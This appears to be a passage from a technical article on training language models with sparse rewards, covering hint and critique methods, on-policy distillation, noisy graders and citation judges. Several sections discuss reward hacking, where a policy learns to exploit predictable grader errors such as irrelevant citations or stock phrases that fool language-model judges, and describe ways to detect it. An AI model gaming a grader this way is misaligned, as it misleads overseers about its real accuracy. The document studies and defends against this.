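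On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, the method mostly sped up learning. With four input numbers, a 3B model scored 0.54 after 200 steps, compared with 0.40 under GRPO, and both methods reached 0.58 after 1,000 steps. A 1.5B model, which succeeded least often, scored slightly lower with the method than with GRPO at 200 steps. This is expected because α multiplies zero when a whole group fails. At a pass rate of 0.001, the method leaves 99% of groups of eight unchanged.

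### Correcting failed attempts

A failed rollout can also become part of a new prompt. Ren and colleagues propose correction-oriented policy optimization (CIPO), in which the policy receives the question and one of its earlier attempts, then writes eight new answers for the usual grader to score. An attempt that went wrong only in its last line is easy to fix, so it leads to correct answers more often than one that went wrong early. The binary reward can therefore distinguish these two kinds of failure, which it can't do in an ordinary group.

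The policy could learn from this to change every answer it is given. To prevent that, the method mixes in successful attempts and subtracts a penalty when the policy turns a right answer into a wrong one. The method also prioritizes questions with moderate pass rates, so it isn't designed for a policy that almost never succeeds.

CIPO scored 64.4 on the mathematics benchmarks and 54.3 on code. Its corrections double the number of rollouts per step, so the fair comparison is with the two larger GRPO runs, which scored at most 61.1 and 52.6. That leaves gains of 3.3 and 1.7 points. The method adds no outside information. A policy can still find its own arithmetic mistake without it, but a policy that wrongly recalled "within a week" gains little from rereading its answer.

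### Written critiques

A written critique can give the policy information it lacks. Song and colleagues, who proved that learning slows in proportion to the drop in pass rate, built two training methods around such critiques. Llama-3.1-8B attempts a task, a 235-billion-parameter model explains what is wrong, and Llama tries again with the explanation in view. The first method trains Llama to give the improved second answer directly from the original question. The second trains it to predict the critique, which gives it a training signal on every token of the critique even if both attempts fail. Neither method needs critiques after training.

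The first method needs a change to the baseline. If all the attempts made after a critique are correct, they get the same reward, and subtracting their mean gives each an advantage of zero. Song and colleagues instead subtract the mean reward of the first attempts, made before the critique. If a policy succeeds once in 1,000 tries without a critique and every time with one, its second attempts then get an advantage of 0.999.

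These are the shares of first attempts that were right, without feedback:

| Task | Before training | GRPO | Second answers | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary Matrix puzzles | 0.1% | 12.5% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path puzzles | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Knights and Knaves puzzles | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| MATH-500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |

The gains are very large where successes were rare and modest where they were common, as the theory of sparse rewards predicts. The puzzles also suit the method because all puzzles of the same type follow the same rules, so an explanation of one helps with the next. The first method did worse when the researchers replaced the critique with a statement that the answer was right or wrong, so the content of the critique matters, not just the second try. However, each critique requires a very large model to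 generate a long output, and a comparison by training steps leaves out this extra computation.

### A stronger model that scores every token

On-policy distillation takes feedback down to single tokens. The policy, here called the student, writes a rollout, and a stronger teacher model computes how probable it finds each token. The reward for token t is

$$r_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

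Suppose the student writes that surgery should take place within a "week". Up to that word, the two models assign similar probabilities, so the rewards are near zero. If the student gave "week" a probability of 60% and the teacher gives it 2%, the reward there is log(0.02/0.6), or −3.4. The student can therefore learn where it went wrong from a single failed rollout, even if none of its rollouts pass. *On-Policy Distillation*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in October 2025, compares this method to a chess program that grades each of a player's own moves, and ordinary distillation to watching a grandmaster play in positions the player will never reach.

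The report is best known for its claim that distillation needs 50–100 times less compute than reinforcement learning with an outcome reward. Other evidence supports a smaller saving. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), the developers of Qwen3 found that distillation took about a tenth of the GPU hours of reinforcement learning and gave better results. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the Thinking Machines work as an independent replication of the Qwen3 recipe. Any such saving also depends on having a teacher model. If no available model does the task well, someone has to train one first, perhaps by the slow reinforcement learning that distillation was meant to replace.

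In one small direct comparison, however, a plain outcome reward did better than denser feedback from a teacher. *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 course project by Gernitis, compared the two by training a 1.7B model on the MATH problem set for 100 steps of 16 rollouts, changing only the reward. Accuracy rose from 37.5% to about 52% with the outcome reward and to 43% with scores from an 8B teacher. The student already solved 30% of test problems in single samples, so the outcome reward wasn't sparse. The teacher's solutions also averaged about 3,200 tokens while the student had a limit of 1,536, so imitating them was partly wasted effort. Still, the result shows that denser feedback isn't always better. Unlike the outcome reward, the teacher's scores measure how closely the student resembles the teacher, not whether its answer is right.

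Token scores can also emphasize the wrong tokens. *Dense Supervision but Sparse Guidance* studied code, and its teacher was a copy of the student that had seen extra feedback. The point where teacher and student disagreed most was in comments or other text outside the program's logic in 45–71% of cases, and it was the main cause of the failure in at most 9%. In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Jin, Min and colleagues report that the signal becomes unstable where the teacher is uncertain, which for factual questions would include the facts it doesn't know.

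These results fit the recommendation in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) to use outcome rewards to train a model strong enough to discover good answers, and token scores to pass what it discovers to a smaller model.

### When the missing piece is a fact

The experiments with hints, lighter penalties, corrections and critiques didn't train models to recall facts, so they provide little evidence about factual accuracy. If a policy has never read the hip guideline, for example, the first half of the answer "within two days" is no help as a hint unless it gives the answer away. Lighter penalties and corrections only rearrange what the policy already believes. A critique or a teacher can help only by supplying the fact, which makes this an indirect form of supervised training on new facts.

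Supervised training on new facts can make a model hallucinate more, according to earlier findings cited by Chen, Asai and colleagues. The *TruthRL* experiments are consistent with this. Supervised fine-tuning without retrieval raised the Llama model's share of wrong answers by 22 points. About two-thirds of that increase corresponds to fewer abstentions, and the rest to fewer right answers. R-Tuning, which used "I don't know" as the target for questions the model had always failed, lowered the share of wrong answers by about 20 points. Examples with unfamiliar facts probably teach the model to answer confidently when it has no basis for an answer. The comparison doesn't prove this, because training on familiar facts would also teach a model not to abstain if none of the examples abstained.

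This changes what a warm start should contain. An example in which the model searches for the guideline, reads the time limit and cites the page teaches a procedure, and the fact comes from the document. If an example instead states the limit from memory, it teaches the policy to state facts whether or not it knows them. A designer can use the pilot data to screen examples answered from memory, keeping only those whose answers the policy has produced itself at least once. The others can be changed to include the document or end in "I don't know".

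## Testing the grader and judging the trained model

Even a well-designed reward fails if the grader accepts too many wrong answers. Suppose 1% of the policy's answers to a set of hard questions are right, and the grader accepts 2% of wrong answers and rejects 7.7% of right ones. Out of 100,000 answers, 1,000 are right, and the grader accepts 923 of them. It also accepts 1,980 of the 99,000 wrong answers, so only 32% of positive rewards go to right answers.

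The 7.7% is the share of real references that Goyal's program rejected. The 2% is an assumption, because a test with at most 12 fakes is too small to measure such a low rate. If ρ₀ is the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts and ρ₁ is the share of right answers that it rejects, the share of positive rewards that go to right answers is

$$\frac{p(1-\rho_1)}{p(1-\rho_1) + (1-p)\rho_0}$$

| Pass rate p | Positive rewards that go to right answers | Rollouts needed, relative to a perfect grader |
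|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4% | 25 |
| 0.01 | 32% | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | 84% | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 98% | 1.2 |

At a pass rate of 1%, eliminating false rejections would raise the share of accepted answers that are correct only from 32% to 34%. Raising that share to 90% would require a grader that accepts no more than about one in 1,000 wrong answers.

### Random and predictable mistakes

The last column of the table assumes that the grader's mistakes are random. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, show that an answer with true reward r then earns on average

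$$(1-\rho_0-\rho_1)\,r + \rho_0$$

In the example, a right answer earns 0.923 on average and a wrong one 0.02. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't affect the average gradient, so random mistakes make the gradient smaller without changing its direction. They also make it noisier. If right and wrong rollouts have gradients of similar size and the baseline is the mean reward, the number of rollouts needed for the same signal-to-noise ratio grows by a factor of

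$$\frac{q(1-q)}{p(1-p)\,(1-\rho_0-\rho_1)^2}$$

where q is the share of all answers that the grader accepts. Random mistakes therefore slow learning most at the start and matter less as the policy improves.

Predictable grader mistakes do more harm. Suppose the 2% of wrong answers that pass all cite a famous but irrelevant trial, and the grader accepts every wrong answer that cites it. At the start, the policy writes these answers about twice as often as right ones, and they earn 1 while right answers earn 0.923. Training would then make citations of the trial more common, and the problem would grow as the policy got better at earning the reward.

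Real graders make predictable mistakes. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which language-model judges accepted 35% to 67% of wrong answers that opened with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step. They also cite an analysis of rule-based mathematics graders in which over 38% of the answers marked wrong were correct.

### Experiments with noisy graders

Cai and colleagues trained four small models on mathematics with different graders. One grader was a program that compares the final answer with the reference and mostly errs by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected format. Another was a language-model judge. In the "appeals" version, a small language model rechecked answers that the program had rejected. The scores are percentages averaged over six benchmarks.

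| Model | Before training | Program | Judge | Program with appeals | Appeals and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

Every model did better when trained with the strict program than with the judge, and training with the judge left Llama worse than it started. Appeals alone lowered the average for three of the four models, perhaps because some wrong answers were accepted along with the right ones. Both results fit the idea that false acceptances do more harm than false rejections.

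The correction in the last column uses the appeals to estimate ρ₁. It gives each accepted answer a weight of ρ₁ and each rejected answer a weight of ρ₁ − 1. These weights equal the original reward minus a constant, so they don't change the average direction of a plain policy gradient. Cai and colleagues point out that GRPO's normalization would cancel such a change, so they pass the weights directly to the update.

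Bypassing the normalization probably explains much of the improvement. A single accepted answer in a group of eight normally gets an advantage of +2.65, even when the grader accepted it by mistake. With ρ₁ at 0.2, the correction gives it only +0.2. In a separate test, accuracy changed little when the researchers used wrong values of ρ₁, which also suggests that the improvement doesn't depend much on the exact error rate.

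The same researchers tried a grader that accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected either 5% or 45% of right answers, depending on their format. Ordinary training with this grader lowered the score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 20.3% before training to 17.6%, while training with the correction raised it to 31.9%.

All of these experiments used mathematics, and the models could already solve a fair share of the problems. The experiments don't test a pass rate of 1%, or a grader that has to read a source.

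### Citation judges with the same score and different errors

In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models as citation judges. They wrote a long report on 25 topics, from beekeeping to black holes, and inserted errors into about 60% of its claims. For each of 624 claim-citation pairs, the judges decided whether the source was relevant and whether it supported the claim. Six language models proposed the reference labels, and a person reviewed every label.

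The cost of a judge did not predict its quality. GPT-5-mini had the highest F1 on relevance, and the confidence intervals of all eight judges overlapped on support. But Leung and colleagues warn that judges with similar F1 can differ greatly in their rates of false acceptance and false rejection, because F1 combines both kinds of error into one number.

Their published figures show how much. Only 115 of the 624 citations supported their claims. These counts, the F1 and Cohen's κ (agreement beyond chance) are enough to work out both error rates. The table gives these rates for two pairs of judges with nearly equal F1 on support, and applies the formula for extra rollouts.

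| Judge | F1 | Bad citations accepted | Good citations rejected | Rollouts needed, p = 0.01 | Rollouts needed, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.671 | 14% | 18% | 27 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.670 | 2% | 45% | 8.8 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.724 | 10% | 19% | 18 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.726 | 3% | 37% | 8.3 | 2.4 |

When good citations are rare, the strict judge in each pair needs less than half as many rollouts as the lenient one, but at a pass rate of 0.5 the lenient judge is slightly better. A designer might start with a strict judge and switch to a lenient one later, although this calculation again assumes random mistakes. The error rates would also differ on a policy's own answers, because Leung and colleagues chose errors that are hard to spot.

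### Testing a grader before training

A test of the grader needs hand-labelled answers. The following procedure gives both error rates without thousands of labels:

1. Sample answers from the starting policy on the training prompts, and run the grader on them.
2. Have a person label about 100 of the *accepted* answers without seeing the grader's reasons.
3. Collect about 300 answers that are known to be right, in the policy's usual format, and count how many the grader rejects.
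4. Sort the mistakes by type, and look for any that a policy could learn to repeat.
5. Compare the grader's accuracy with that of a rule that always gives the same verdict.

Labelling accepted answers is an efficient way to measure false acceptances, because every false acceptance is among them. In the opening example, the grader accepts 2.9% of all answers. If 68 of 100 accepted answers are wrong, the false-acceptance rate is 0.029 × 0.68 / 0.99, or 2%. A random sample of 100 wrong answers would contain only about two false acceptances. Step 3 uses answers known to be right because a sample of rejected answers would rarely contain any. In this example, only about one rejected answer in 1,260 is right.

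Step 5 matters when most answers should get the same verdict. Naboulsi's citation checker agreed with hand labels on 96% of 50 citations, but a checker that called every citation real would have scored 88%. On a later sample with more fakes, the checker's advantage was much clearer, with 72% accuracy compared with 55% for calling everything real.

The later sample also showed that the database lookup, which had seemed reliable when it confirmed a citation, was often wrong. Only 12 of 20 citations it had confirmed were correctly labelled, and these had gone through without a second check. The language-model judge looked only at citations that the lookup had not confirmed. When it overruled the lookup and called a citation real, it was right 43 times out of 45. Naboulsi then had the judge re-examine 6,852 of the citations that the lookup had confirmed.

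The format of the test answers also makes a large difference. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested reference checkers on two sets. One contained genuine references from clean bibliographic records and edited versions as fakes, and the other contained references from real manuscripts. GPT-5.2 rejected none of the genuine references in the clean set but 48% of those in the manuscript set, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 94% and 26%. A designer who tested only on the clean set would have picked GPT-5.2, which wrongly rejected more of the genuine references in real manuscripts.

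GPTZero, a commercial detector, caught 72% of the fakes in both sets, which Shi, Sun and colleagues take as evidence that the generated fakes are realistic. That similarity is misleading, because GPTZero's rate of false rejections rose from 18% to 47% between the two sets. Exact text matching doesn't solve the problem of messy references either. When the researchers used it in place of the language-model judge in their own system, it rejected roughly half of the genuine references.

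### Missing evidence and several valid sources

A grader often fails because it can't reach the evidence. Naboulsi's judge could not verify 2.7% of the 6,852 citations it re-examined, and in at least 24% of those cases it reported that a website had refused access. The share it could not verify was higher in medicine (3.6%) than in other academic fields (2.2%).

Leaving citations marked "could not check" out of the score is a reasonable compromise, provided that the designer tracks how common they are. Counting them as failures trains the policy to avoid paywalled journals, however good they are, and counting them as successes means the policy can earn reward with obscure references that no one can look up. A steady rise in uncheckable citations would suggest that they help the policy score higher.

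Evidence also goes out of date. If a new guideline shortened the limit for hip surgery to 36 hours, a grader using older saved pages would reject the new answer and accept the old one. Saved pages and reference answers should have dates so that someone can update them or remove the question.

When several sources support the same claim, the labeller should open the cited source and judge whether it supports the claim. Comparing the citation with a reference list would count good alternatives as errors, as happened with some citations in *ATTRICITE*.

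### When a web-based judge changes

A judge that searches the web can change during a run even if nobody edits its prompt. Naboulsi's 31,980 verdicts, in the order in which the judge gave them, fall into three periods:

| Verdicts | Given without any checking | Real | Fabricated | Could not verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 16,500 | 1.6% | 46.4% | 36.9% | 16.7% |
| Next 7,500 | 12.9% | 37.1% | 49.1% | 13.8% |
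| Last 7,980 | 1.1% | 43.2% | 49.8% | 7.1% |

The mix of models and questions was almost the same in all three periods, so the citations don't explain the change. The share of the judge's reports that recorded no checking rose in the second period and returned to normal in the third, but the share of "fabricated" verdicts stayed high. A designer who monitored only the amount of searching would have wrongly concluded that the problem was over.

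Naboulsi then had the judge repeat 500 verdicts from the first two periods, using identical prompts. Only nine citations switched between "real" and "fabricated". Most of the changed verdicts were on citations the judge had earlier been unable to verify. How a reward treats uncertain cases can therefore cause much of its drift.

During training, a change like this would look as if the policy had suddenly begun to invent more references. To tell the two apart, a designer can regrade the same 200 labelled answers at every checkpoint. The answers don't change, so any shift in the verdicts beyond the judge's usual randomness comes from the grader. Saving the retrieved pages before training, as Chen, Asai and colleagues did, removes one cause of drift.

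### What to log during training

The average reward rises both when the policy improves and when it exploits the grader. Several other measurements help to tell which is happening:

| Measurement | Warning sign | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Groups with identical rewards, split into all right and all wrong | Either share keeps growing | Prompts too easy, or a collapse into failure |
| Answer length | Falls while the reward rises | The policy leaves out useful detail |
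| Claims per answer, true and false | True claims fall along with false ones | Vague answers |
| Citations per answer | A steep rise or fall | Citing everything, or avoiding risk |
| Abstentions | Rise on questions the starting model answered correctly | Reward for abstaining too high |
| Divergence from the starting model | Climbs faster than the reward | KL penalty too weak |

The split in the first row is necessary because a total of 40% could mean either that the policy has mastered many prompts or that it can't answer them. Average length is ambiguous too, since a mix of very short and very long answers can have a normal average. For abstentions, the pilot data show which questions the starting model could answer.

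None of these measurements directly detects false acceptances. To find them, a second grader can score about 100 answers at each checkpoint, and a person can read some of those on which the graders disagree. If the training reward rises while the second grader's score stays flat, the policy is probably learning to exploit the first grader's weaknesses. Leung and colleagues cite recent work that found this pattern after training with weak judges. Counts of repeated references, like those in Goyal's audit, can catch cruder exploits.

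Saving many checkpoints is also worthwhile. Under two learning-rate schedules, Goyal's 3B and 8B models both scored best at step 750 and then declined. Goyal suspects that drift from the starting model caused the decline.

### Judging the trained model

The final test should use a different grader from the one in training, and preferably a different kind of check. Chen, Asai and colleagues used Qwen3-32B as the grader in training, where it checked the whole reply for contradictions. For the test, GPT-4.1 extracted the claims and GPT-4.1-mini checked whether documents supported each one. Changing only the model would be less informative, because two language models can favor the same style or miss the same kind of error.

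The test questions should cover topics that were not in training, because a new question about a fact from the training set mainly tests memorization. For a search policy, sources published after the training data are a good choice, as in the *ATTRICITE* experiment.

A model's hallucination rate can fall even as the model loses knowledge. Suppose a model gives 45% right answers before training and 30% afterwards, with many more abstentions. If its accuracy returns to the original level when the prompt forbids abstention, as it roughly did for Binary RAR, the model has only become more cautious. If its accuracy rises only to 33% under that prompt, the model has probably lost some of its ability to recall facts.

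For long answers, both the number of true claims and the share of false ones matter. A reply with 8 true claims and 2 false ones has the same hallucination rate as one with 40 true claims and 10 false ones, but is much less detailed. Citation relevance needs its own score. Tests of mathematics, coding and following instructions show whether training has damaged abilities that the reward didn't measure.

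Short-answer scores also depend on the penalty for a wrong answer. The table shows recalculated scores for Wei and colleagues' two Llama models with retrieval, one trained with a binary reward and one with a ternary reward. A right answer adds one point, an abstention adds none, and a wrong answer subtracts the penalty.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Binary reward | Ternary reward | Always abstaining |
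|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.2 | 44.4 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 40.3 | 39.7 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 28.4 | 35.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 25.6 | 0 |
| 3 | −90.9 | −12.0 | 0 |

The ranking of the two models changes at a penalty of about 0.27. At a penalty of 3, a model that never answers scores higher than both. A single leaderboard score therefore depends on how heavily it penalizes errors, and someone choosing a model for medical advice may need a different penalty. Publishing the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions lets readers apply their own.

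### Citation scores of frontier models

Even among the strongest models that Onweller and colleagues tested, the share of claims supported by the cited page ranged from 39% to 77%. Fewer than half of the open-source models produced a report with citations in a single attempt.

The accuracy of cited claims fell by about 42% on average across two frontier models as the number of tool calls rose from 2 to 150. A citation test should therefore use as many searches as the model will make in practice, because a test with fewer searches could make a research agent look much more reliable than it is.

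Grader errors affect these scores too. If a judge accepts a share ρ₀ of bad citations and rejects a share ρ₁ of good ones, the true support rate is

$$\frac{\text{measured rate} - \rho_0}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}$$

A published support rate is hard to interpret without the judge's two error rates. If the judge made errors as often as GPT-5.4-mini did in Leung and colleagues' test, a measured rate of 48%, like GPT-5.4's, would mean a true rate of about 50%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rates, it would mean a true rate of about 87%. The test used deliberately difficult examples, so these error rates are probably too extreme for ordinary reports.
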